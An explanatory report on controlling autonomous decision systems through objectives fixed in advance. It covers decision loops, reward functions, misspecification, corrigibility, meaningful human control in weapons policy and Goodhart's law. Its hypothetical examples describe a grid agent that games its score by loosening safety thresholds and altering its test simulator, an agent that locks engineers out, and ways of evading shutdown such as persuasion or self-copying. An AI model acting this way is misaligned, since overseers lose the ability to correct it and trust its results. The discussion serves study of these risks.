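# Keeping Autonomous Decision Systems Under Objectives Fixed by Humans

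## Decision loops and objectives fixed before deployment

An autonomous decision system is a machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings, interprets what it observes, decides what to do and acts, without a person approving each step. Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and software agents built on language models all work this way to some degree. Since nobody approves the individual decisions, the people responsible for the system usually control it through an objective they choose before it is deployed, such as a temperature to keep, a score to raise, a ranked list of goals or a page of written instructions. The objective is fixed if they do not revise it afterwards in light of what happens. How well a fixed objective controls the system depends on how the system makes decisions and on what exactly people have fixed.

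### The decision loop

The cycle's common name, the OODA loop, comes from military theory. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a fighter pilot's work as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. He was using the phrase by the mid-1970s. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still presented the steps as a straight sequence in 1989 and only needed a sketch of the loop in the early 1990s, for his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

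The version of the drawing in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* also shows what feeds into the first two of the four steps. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and feedback from the pilot's earlier actions. Orientation, the step where the pilot makes sense of these, draws on previous experience, new information, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. Decision is labelled "hypothesis" and action is labelled "test". A pilot who banks left is testing a guess about the opponent, and the next observation shows whether the guess was right.

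In a decision loop, the system's action changes what it observes afterwards, and the system interprets each observation using information carried over from earlier rounds. A simple spam filter, by contrast, has a fixed input-output response. It always gives the same message the same label, and the label has no effect on which message arrives next.

Machines have these features to very different degrees. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The warmer room changes the next reading, which closes the loop, but there is hardly any orientation because one rule covers every case. An autopilot has more to interpret. It estimates the aircraft's position and motion from several imperfect instruments and corrects for gusts, but a basic one still only holds the heading and altitude that the crew entered. A coding agent, a language model that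 can edit files and run programs, interprets much more. It reads an error report, forms an explanation of the cause, edits the code and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it may drop that explanation and try another. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) compares such an agent to Boyd's pilot and cites the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop."

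*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that newer autonomous systems differ from classical control systems in degree. Classical control already uses feedback to hold a process near a set value against disturbances that engineers modelled beforehand. Newer systems also re-estimate their situation, make new plans and recover when the task or the environment changes.

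Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, says a system decides autonomously when it takes the action that best serves its goals given its beliefs, meaning its stored picture of how the world is and how it may develop. In one of Rakow's examples, a car must decide whether to turn before another car has passed, but its faulty perception makes it mistake fast cars for slow ones and slow cars for fast ones. Engineers could still make the car drive well by giving it a table that pairs each mistaken belief with the correct manoeuvre. Its decisions would not be autonomous in Rakow's sense, because the table would make it turn when, according to its own beliefs, turning would cause a collision.

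On this account, goals and beliefs together explain what an autonomous system does. The beliefs change constantly in operation, so designers can settle only the goals in advance. Rakow's scheme ranks these goals by priority: reach the destination within a given time, keep to the speed limit, keep a safe distance and, by all means, avoid severe collisions. Boyd's drawing, by contrast, has no label for a goal. A pilot already has one when entering the cockpit, but somebody has to supply a machine with its goal.

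INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) describes the common reading of Boyd's theory, that the shorter loop always wins, as an over-simplification. But speed helps explain why people give up approving each step. If a machine completes a cycle in a second and a person needs a minute to check it, checking takes up nearly all of the time.

### State, action, policy, reward and return

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that develops and maintains a utility company's electricity grid software. The agent receives requests, incoming data and logs from tests and daily use. It can change the code, run tests and operate the software. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests meant to measure performance and risk.

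Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores, has a standard vocabulary for a set-up like this, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lays out. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: which lines carry how much load, which version of the software is running, which sensors report trouble. The agent seldom sees all of it. It gets partial observations and uses them to update an internal estimate, which is roughly what Boyd meant by orientation. An *action* is whatever the agent does next, such as changing a line of code. The *policy* is the rule that turns the current estimate into an action; in a modern system it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The *reward* is a number that a reward function assigns to taking a given action in a given state. The *return*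 is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Because the world is partly unpredictable, the agent can only aim at the average return that a policy would bring:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0,\pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the first step's reward counts. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each step is a day, an outage a hundred days from now counts about 37% as much as one today.

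The best policy is defined as the one with the highest $V$. For the grid agent, $R$ might subtract a point for each outage and add a point for each test passed. Two ways of running the grid that produce the same number of outages and the same number of passed tests each day then count as equally good, however much the company would prefer one of them.

Marklund and colleagues simplify this picture. They assign reward to a whole outcome, meaning the complete record of what the agent observes, rather than to single steps. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected reward, which they intend as a model of a very capable agent. A real agent learns by approximation, with an algorithm adjusting the weights so that actions with high returns become more likely. After training, the policy may run without anything computing a reward.

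### Intended, specified and learned objectives

"The agent's objective" can therefore mean three different things. The *intended objective* is what the people responsible want the system to bring about, in this case dependable electricity without danger to people or equipment. The *specified objective* is what they wrote down or encoded, here the outage count and the test results. It is also called a proxy because it stands in for the intended objective. The *learned goal* is the goal that best describes what the trained system competently pursues, regardless of what anyone specified. This term describes behaviour and does not imply that the machine has desires.

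In Marklund and colleagues' example, the specified objective differs from the intended one. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore lower the outage count by loosening the thresholds, and it can keep passing the simulation tests by modifying the simulator. These changes give it an excellent score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Such a gap between what people want and what they specified is called a *misspecification*.

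A variation on the example, not taken from Marklund and colleagues, shows how the learned goal can differ from the specified objective. Suppose that during training every outage set off an alarm on the operators' dashboard, and nothing else did. An agent that prevents outages and an agent that prevents alarms would earn the same scores, and training could produce either. After deployment, the company installs more sensitive sensors, which raise alarms at harmless fluctuations. An agent that learned to prevent alarms starts switching off healthy lines to stop the alarms. This increases outages, so the agent does badly even by the company's own score.

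Even a score that encoded everything the company wanted would not have prevented this, because nothing in training separated a sound grid from a quiet dashboard. An agent can therefore learn a goal that differs from the intended objective even when that objective is specified correctly, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. Conversely, an agent trained with a flawed score might still learn the intended objective. If it never had access to the thresholds or the simulator during training, it might learn to keep the grid running by actually repairing faults, even though the score would have rewarded cheating. The company could not tell from the score that this good result was luck.

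### Where the objective resides, and what "fixed" excludes

A thermostat's objective is a number on a dial, but Marklund and colleagues list several possible sources of reward for the coding agent. One is a reward function that engineers write in code, which might count how many unit tests (small checks on single pieces of software) the program passes. Anyone who can read the code can see what counts towards the score and, with some effort, what does not.

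The reward function can also come from human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two excerpts from records of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers derive the reward function from its predictions. The specified objective is then encoded in that network's weights, where nobody can read it as a list of aims. Developers can also derive rewards from a constitution, a document of principles such as that the system should be helpful, harmless and honest. They can combine all of these sources.

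A written instruction can also go directly to the deployed model as part of its input. The wording stays the same, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it on each pass through the loop. The policy's weights are another place to look for the objective, since they encode the learned goal used in operation, whether or not that goal matches anything the developers wrote.

A system whose objective is fixed can still change its behaviour. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gives the example of checkers programs. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and always chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviewed the record of past games and changed those weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who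 had programmed it. Its strategy had changed a great deal, but its objective was still to win at checkers.

The thermostat's dial is a harder case, because people turn it during use. But if the machine's objective is to keep the room at whatever temperature the dial shows, turning the dial changes an input and leaves the objective fixed. A fixed objective rules out a machine that treats human conduct during operation as evidence about what its objective ought to be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, identifies this flow of information about preferences, from people to machines at run-time, as the main difference between the usual way of building AI and the one he proposes. Uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only if more evidence can arrive. A machine that gives equal odds to two reward functions, and will never learn more about which is right,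 should act exactly as if it had been given their average.

An objective is also not fixed in the strict sense if people revise it after deployment. A utility company that rewrites its agent's score after each failure, for example, has a fixed objective only between rewrites. Rewriting the score helps only if a failure leaves enough time to do it.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's standard model

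In a lecture given in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, Wiener argued that people may be too slow to control the machines they build. He was answering a common assumption that machines remain open to human interference because humans made them. Machines work much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, he replied, and learning machines find strategies their programmers did not foresee. People may not understand such a strategy until long after the machine has finished. An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and people may not know in time if the machine handles its data faster than they can follow.

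Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that the purpose they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Later writers on AI quote this sentence of his most. He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a graver example, a machine learns to wage war from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while the country fails to survive.

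Wiener's evidence was thin by present standards, consisting of some checkers programs, hypothetical cases and a few stories about wishes granted too literally. But his argument does not depend much on this evidence, and it includes a condition that is easily left out when he is quoted. The purpose has to be right *if* people cannot interfere. Where they can see what is happening and step in, a roughly correct purpose may be enough.

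Russell's account is broader. He describes a standard model of AI, in which people build machines to optimize a fixed, known objective: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." He traces it to an old idea of rationality. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be viewed as maximizing expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent values a result. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. AI researchers adopted this as their definition of intelligence. A route planner minimizes a cost function, and a reinforcement learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, as in the formula above. Control theory, statistics and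 economics work in much the same way.

Russell thinks the definition is reasonable for people but a mistake for machines, because the objectives that matter are in the people. It causes no problem in Go, where the rules completely define winning, but he sees very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly outside such artificial settings. His argument rests on the difficulty of specifying objectives, not on experiments. Marklund and colleagues have since made a version of it precise with a theorem, which they apply to the grid agent. Wiener left open the possibility that people could interfere if they noticed the problem in time. Russell argues that even then they could have lost the ability to interfere, because a capable enough machine with the wrong fixed objective may act in advance to make sure it achieves that objective.

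How far this applies to current systems depends partly on how closely they resemble optimizers. A route planner searches for the route that scores best on its objective. Agents built on language models fit the standard model more loosely. Developers train them with rewards, but in operation such an agent need not compute an expected return or pick the action that maximizes it. A real coding agent only approximates a perfect maximizer like the grid agent that Marklund and colleagues analyse.

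## What it means for a machine to be subordinate to people

A machine is subordinate to people when it acts on objectives that people set and people can still correct it. Fixing an objective in advance does nothing to keep the machine correctable. If a utility company gives its grid software agent a score to raise and then loses the ability to change the software, the agent may keep working to raise that score, but it is no longer subordinate. Wiener had this situation in mind when he advised people to be certain of the purpose beforehand.

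### Obedience, alignment and corrigibility

Carrying out every instruction it receives does not make a grid agent subordinate to the company, because such an agent would also obey an intruder who had stolen an operator's password. A subordinate agent may have to refuse an order to stay under the company's objectives. For example, if the company has forbidden anyone to loosen the safety thresholds, the agent must refuse an operator who asks it to do so.

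A machine is aligned when the goal it pursues matches what people want from it. Suppose an agent that runs a company's power grid has learned exactly what the company wants, and it locks the engineers out of the software because it correctly predicts that their next update would cause an outage. The agent is aligned, and the company has electricity that day. But the engineers cannot distinguish this agent from one with a slightly wrong goal that locked them out for a worse reason, and they can no longer intervene in either case.

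Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the responsible people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave four conditions for it:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
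4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The other conditions rule out ways an agent could undermine shutdown while still meeting the condition about tolerating it. Without touching the button, the agent could talk the operators out of pressing it, do nothing when the cable to it corrodes, or start a copy of itself on a server that has no button.

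A machine could meet all four conditions for corrigibility and still not be subordinate, because corrigibility does not concern what the machine does when nobody is correcting it. For example, a machine that behaved at random and shut down on request would be corrigible. Giving a machine an objective set by humans does not make it corrigible either, since it may resist a reset that would stop it from achieving that objective.

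### Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

These terms describe the machine, whereas Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from the people in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers who warn about losing control to AI rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or winning an honest lottery, because no one can do it reliably.

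Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets the goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to achieve them. In their simplest example, a person uses a thermostat with heating and cooling to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. They argue that control has four requirements.

The entity must be able to set goals and *reset* them. Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below. A lower goal can become unattainable or stop serving the one above it, and an entity that cannot then replace it has lost some control. In the grid example, reducing the outage count is an operational goal that serves the higher goal of dependable electricity. Once the agent starts lowering the count by loosening thresholds, the company needs to be able to drop that goal. It cannot if the objective stays fixed while the agent runs.

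The system also needs a working *control loop* of sensing, decision-making and intervention. This is close to Boyd's loop with its first two steps combined. The decision-maker needs a good model of the environment to choose well. Chin and colleagues take this point from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A system can also run such a loop on its own subsystems, so the company needs a loop around the agent's, in which it watches the agent, judges its conduct and intervenes.

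*Requisite variety* is Ashby's term for having enough different responses to counter whatever the environment may do. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice, and only what it will do counts. A heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weaker one. Likewise, a human operator who would never dare to use the off switch adds nothing to the company's control of the system.

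The remaining requirement is that *subsystems have aligned goals*. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. They can also be irrelevant to each other, as when a delivery company's driver is learning the guitar after work. The company cannot directly change the driver's goals, so it uses bonuses and rules. It can modify the truck directly, for example by having the brakes rebuilt. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as an entity with goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, which makes it more like the driver than the truck. A subordinate AI system would then use its own judgment, as the driver does, but people could modify it as freely as the company can modify the truck.

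Variety in what an agent may do often conflicts with alignment. A driver who is allowed to do more can cope better with a closed road, but also has more ways to depart from what the company wants. People accept the same tradeoff when they use any autonomous decision system.

The account is broad enough to cover both a thermostat's owner and the whole field of mathematics, but this breadth makes it somewhat imprecise. For Chin and colleagues, what counts as plausible or reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the grid agent and still disagree about whether the company controls it.

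### In, on and off the loop

Military writers usually describe control by where a person is relative to the machine's decision loop. In Wood's (2026) terms, a human is *in the loop* if they take a direct part in the system's decisions. A human is *on the loop* if the system carries out its task without human input but they can override it at any time. A system is *off the loop* if nobody can guide or override it once it has started. Autonomous decision systems are on-the-loop or off-the-loop systems, since nobody approves their individual steps.

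Whether a human is in or out of the loop depends on which decisions the loop includes. A November 2024 article in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an object on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the object and calculates the best course to hit it. The human is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire at the target, but out of it if it covers only the choice of course.

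A person in the loop may also contribute very little. Wood discusses decision support systems, which sift intelligence and recommend targets but leave every strike to a human. People tend to trust such recommendations, especially when they think the machine has considered more information than they have. An analyst who approves whatever appears on the screen has, in Wood's phrase, offloaded the will to the machine. That analyst, though in the loop, has less control than an officer who planned a mission carefully and then let an off-the-loop weapon carry it out.

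### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over individual attacks. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Wood quotes and disputes.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Suppose the grid agent has to cut power to one district and picks the one with a hospital. If the hospital made no difference to its choice, the agent fails tracking. If nobody who designed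 or approved the agent understood that it might face such choices, it fails tracing. A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. A timer that switches off the street lights at midnight fails tracking because it responds to no reasons, but it meets the tracing condition because the person who set it understood well enough what it would do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies that the law has only ever required this of the people who use weapons, not of the weapons themselves. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers.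 The thermostat did not take the colleague into account, but in Wood's view it was under the owner's control throughout, and the owner was careless.

This argument is persuasive for the thermostat because the owner could easily have thought of the visitor. It is less persuasive for a machine that operates in thousands of different situations, because nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. It is unfair to call the owner careless in that case, and a machine that responded to such facts by itself would be much more valuable.

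Wood also complains that the best-known works insisting on meaningful human control often do not specify what it would look like in practice. When campaigners do specify it, as direct control over each attack, Wood calls it a disguised ban that would also cover anti-missile defences few people object to. Official wording has not become much more definite, and leaves somebody to decide later what is appropriate. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

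### Whether setting the objective in advance is enough

If control need not mean approving each attack, perhaps people can exercise all of it beforehand. The argument runs as follows:

1. People control a machine if its effects follow from their choices and they could foreseeably have changed those effects by choosing differently.
2. Someone who knows a machine's limits can choose its objective and conditions of use so that only a foreseeable range of effects is possible.
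3. Once the machine is running, it only executes the process that those choices set up.
4. So people can control a machine without approving or overseeing anything it does in operation, and setting the objective in advance is sufficient.

Wood draws on military practice to make the best case that people can control a weapon they cannot steer after release. Soldiers already use such weapons, including anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, and few people think this is wrong in itself. A newer anti-tank weapon finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, load a list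 of markings it must not strike, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. A weapon with a five-mile range will not hit a city fifty miles away. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people write the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them, and holds that control requires people in the policy loop.

In this example, though, control comes mainly from the limits on place, time and sensors, rather than from the objective. Without those limits, "Destroy armoured vehicles" would be a reckless instruction. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon, and excludes systems that keep learning in the field. The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument draws, namely that a competent person can control a machine in advance by giving it an objective together with tight limits, provided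 the machine does not change.

The AMRAAM passes this test fairly easily. It determines only its course, and every course it might calculate ends at the same aircraft, so the pilot gives up nothing that matters by not choosing. The weak point comes when the missile's own radar takes over, because the pilot has to be confident that it will pick up the same object shown on the pilot's screen. That depends on what else might be in that airspace by then, which the pilot can usually judge because the missile gets there quickly.

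The argument is harder to make for what White (2026), of the US Army War College, calls a predict-act system. Such a system predicts what is about to happen, attaches a confidence score to the prediction, and acts if the score crosses a preset threshold, with no human decision in between. White says that ship and ground defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome already work this way, as do Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves when jammed. People choose the threshold beforehand, so in a formal sense the system's actions follow from their choice.

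A little decision theory shows how much that choice has to carry. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real, $B$ the harm of ignoring a real threat and $C$ the harm of acting on a false one. Acting has the lower expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,C \le p\,B, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The threshold should be 0.99 if a mistaken strike is 99 times as bad as a missed threat, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. Setting it therefore means judging how bad one mistake is compared with the other, which changes with the situation. White accordingly wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis, where a false alarm could start a war, and to accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. A threshold that suits one of these situations is badly wrong in the other, so someone has to notice when the situation changes and reset it.

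The formula also depends on the confidence score being a true probability. White points out that an enemy can feed a neural network false signals to trigger a response that suits the enemy, and that models trained on past events cannot recognize events unlike them. The score may then be 0.99 when the real probability is close to zero. The person who set the threshold could not have foreseen which scenes would produce such scores, so the premise about foreseeable effects fails.

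It fails again when two such systems face each other. White compares this to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. In White's hypothetical scenario, a sensor glitch makes one nuclear-armed state's system act, which triggers another's before any leader knows there is a crisis. White's proposed safeguards, including circuit breakers and defaults that favour restraint, might prevent this. But neither side's commanders could have predicted the result from their own rules, however carefully they wrote them.

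Advance authorization is therefore strongest when the task is short and the setting is narrow. If a weapon switches itself off after an hour, its commander can change the policy before the next launch. If a grid agent runs for a year without review, the company has no such chance to change the policy when the agent encounters situations the company didn't foresee.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva decision

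The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, relies heavily on advance authorization. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. As Providence noted in 2024, the only commitment in US defence policy to keep a human in the loop concerned nuclear weapons, though officials often reassure audiences that the directive requires it.

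The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target does not count as a group. Wood imagines a soldier who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. The directive would class that weapon as autonomous. Homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximises the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets.

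The directive's main requirements are these:

- The Department of Defense must test the weapon realistically, including against adversaries who adapt to it.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and activate and deactivate its functions.
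- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three before it enters service. They review it again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.
- Before it enters service, testers must have shown that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The rule about breaking off restores some control during the operation, as a monitor does when it returns a decision to people. The rule about reprogramming is close to the ability to reset goals that Chin and colleagues ask for, but it concerns how quickly people can correct the weapon once they notice a fault, and they may notice only after an attack.

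The review requirement has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities.

These rules come from the January 2023 text and may already have changed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS welcomed the planned update but argued that it would matter only if it revised the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,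 also favours updating the definitions. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Governments have so far agreed only to start writing international rules. They made that decision on November 21, 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, after 13 years of talks, and left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both opposed binding rules.

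### Doubts about subordination as an aim

Even a perfectly subordinate machine might not give people what they need. Chin and colleagues care about whether people can still achieve their own goals, so they do not make control over AI systems a condition of being in control. AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm courts, and fake submissions can overwhelm journals, even when every system involved does just what its user asked. Judges and editors then lose some control, although no machine has taken it. It also matters whose control is at stake, since a weapon that is fully subordinate to its commander gives no control to the people it is aimed at.

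Tight control at one level can also weaken control at another. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution has to give up some control over details to reach its larger goals. A manager who dictates every step to a skilled researcher is unlikely to get a good solution to a hard problem. A company that made its grid agent ask before each edit would have the same difficulty and would lose the speed it bought the agent for.

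In a 2022 paper, Sven Nyholm questioned on moral grounds the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over others often is not, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm thinks the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what that wish represents. Control over a machine that works as part of one's own agency would be closer to self-control. Chin and colleagues mention a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that limited but still considerable control over AI is desirable.

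How seriously to take Nyholm's doubt depends on what the machines are. Wood holds that they have no will and only execute processes. If so, a subordinate machine is a tool that extends its user's will, and the machine cannot be wronged. If a future system had interests of its own, the comparison with slavery would be harder to dismiss. Even then, the comparison would be a clearer objection to owning the system than to keeping the means to stop it from doing harm.

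The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different worry with a story about humans who serve ants too narrowly. The humans understand far more than the ants, but most of that understanding goes unused if they do only what the ants know how to ask for. People might likewise hold a very capable machine to objectives that reflect only what people understood when they wrote them. This is a stronger objection to fixing objectives permanently than to keeping the machine open to correction, since people who can change an objective can broaden it as they learn. But they would have to learn much of this from the machine, and they might not be able to follow its explanations, just as ants could not follow ours.

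## When the written objective leaves out what people want

An objective fixed in advance covers only what its designers thought of and managed to express. In the Greek story, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved when his food turned to gold too. He did want gold, but he also wanted to eat and had not thought to say so. Much misspecification comes from omissions like this. Designers can also include the right thing but measure it badly, as the utility company did when it counted protective shutdowns as failures.

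People who set targets for other people know the problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings. In reinforcement learning, the same failure is called reward hacking, where a system optimizes an imperfect proxy and does poorly on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the course.

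A measure can remain good after it becomes a target, so Goodhart's law is false when stated as a universal rule. A thermostat's reading, for example, serves as a target all winter and remains a good measure of the room's temperature, at least if the heater isn't next to it. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out mathematically when a proxy fails and how bad the results can get.

### A limited resource and a forgotten attribute

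*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that are correct but incomplete. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Once resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

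The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J<L$, and increases with each of those $J$. The machine changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. This is the model's only assumption about how the machine works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about such a machine. The first is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This need not be bad, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

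Their other theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimizing the proxy will bring the person down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or leaves the person worse off than $u$.
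- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on the proxy and on the level picked.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a machine can raise to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Compactness typically holds when people value each further unit of an attribute less, or when each further unit requires giving up more of the others. It fails when the attributes are the balances of two bank accounts with the same owner, who loses nothing however much money a machine moves from one to the other.

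Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

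Suppose the system starts at $(1,1,7,7)$, with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to exactly 100. If the system then raises revenue and engagement equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

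At the start, a small gain in revenue lowers diversity by only a seventh as much. At $(5,5,5,5)$ the loss in diversity equals the gain in revenue, and at $(7,7,1,1)$ it is seven times as large. Nearly all of the net loss in utility comes at the end, where the proxy rises by about 0.14 and utility falls by almost 2. A company that tested the system only on the way from 2 to 10 would have seen the proxy and utility rise together and had good reason to trust the proxy.

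The final state is only about 2 points worse than the start. The loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Even if they could, the system would gain nothing, because resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so a negative value uses as much as a positive one of the same size. The theorem allows much lower minimums and assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some resources.

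Under a different resource limit, not taken from the paper, the loss can then grow without bound. Suppose the limit is $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 4$ and all four attributes start at 0, which is the best possible state. If the machine drives diversity and well-being down to a floor of −10, the proxy rises from 0 to about 1.39 and utility falls to about −18.6. If the floor is −1,000 instead, the machine gains less than a further 0.0001 on the proxy, while utility falls to about −1,999.

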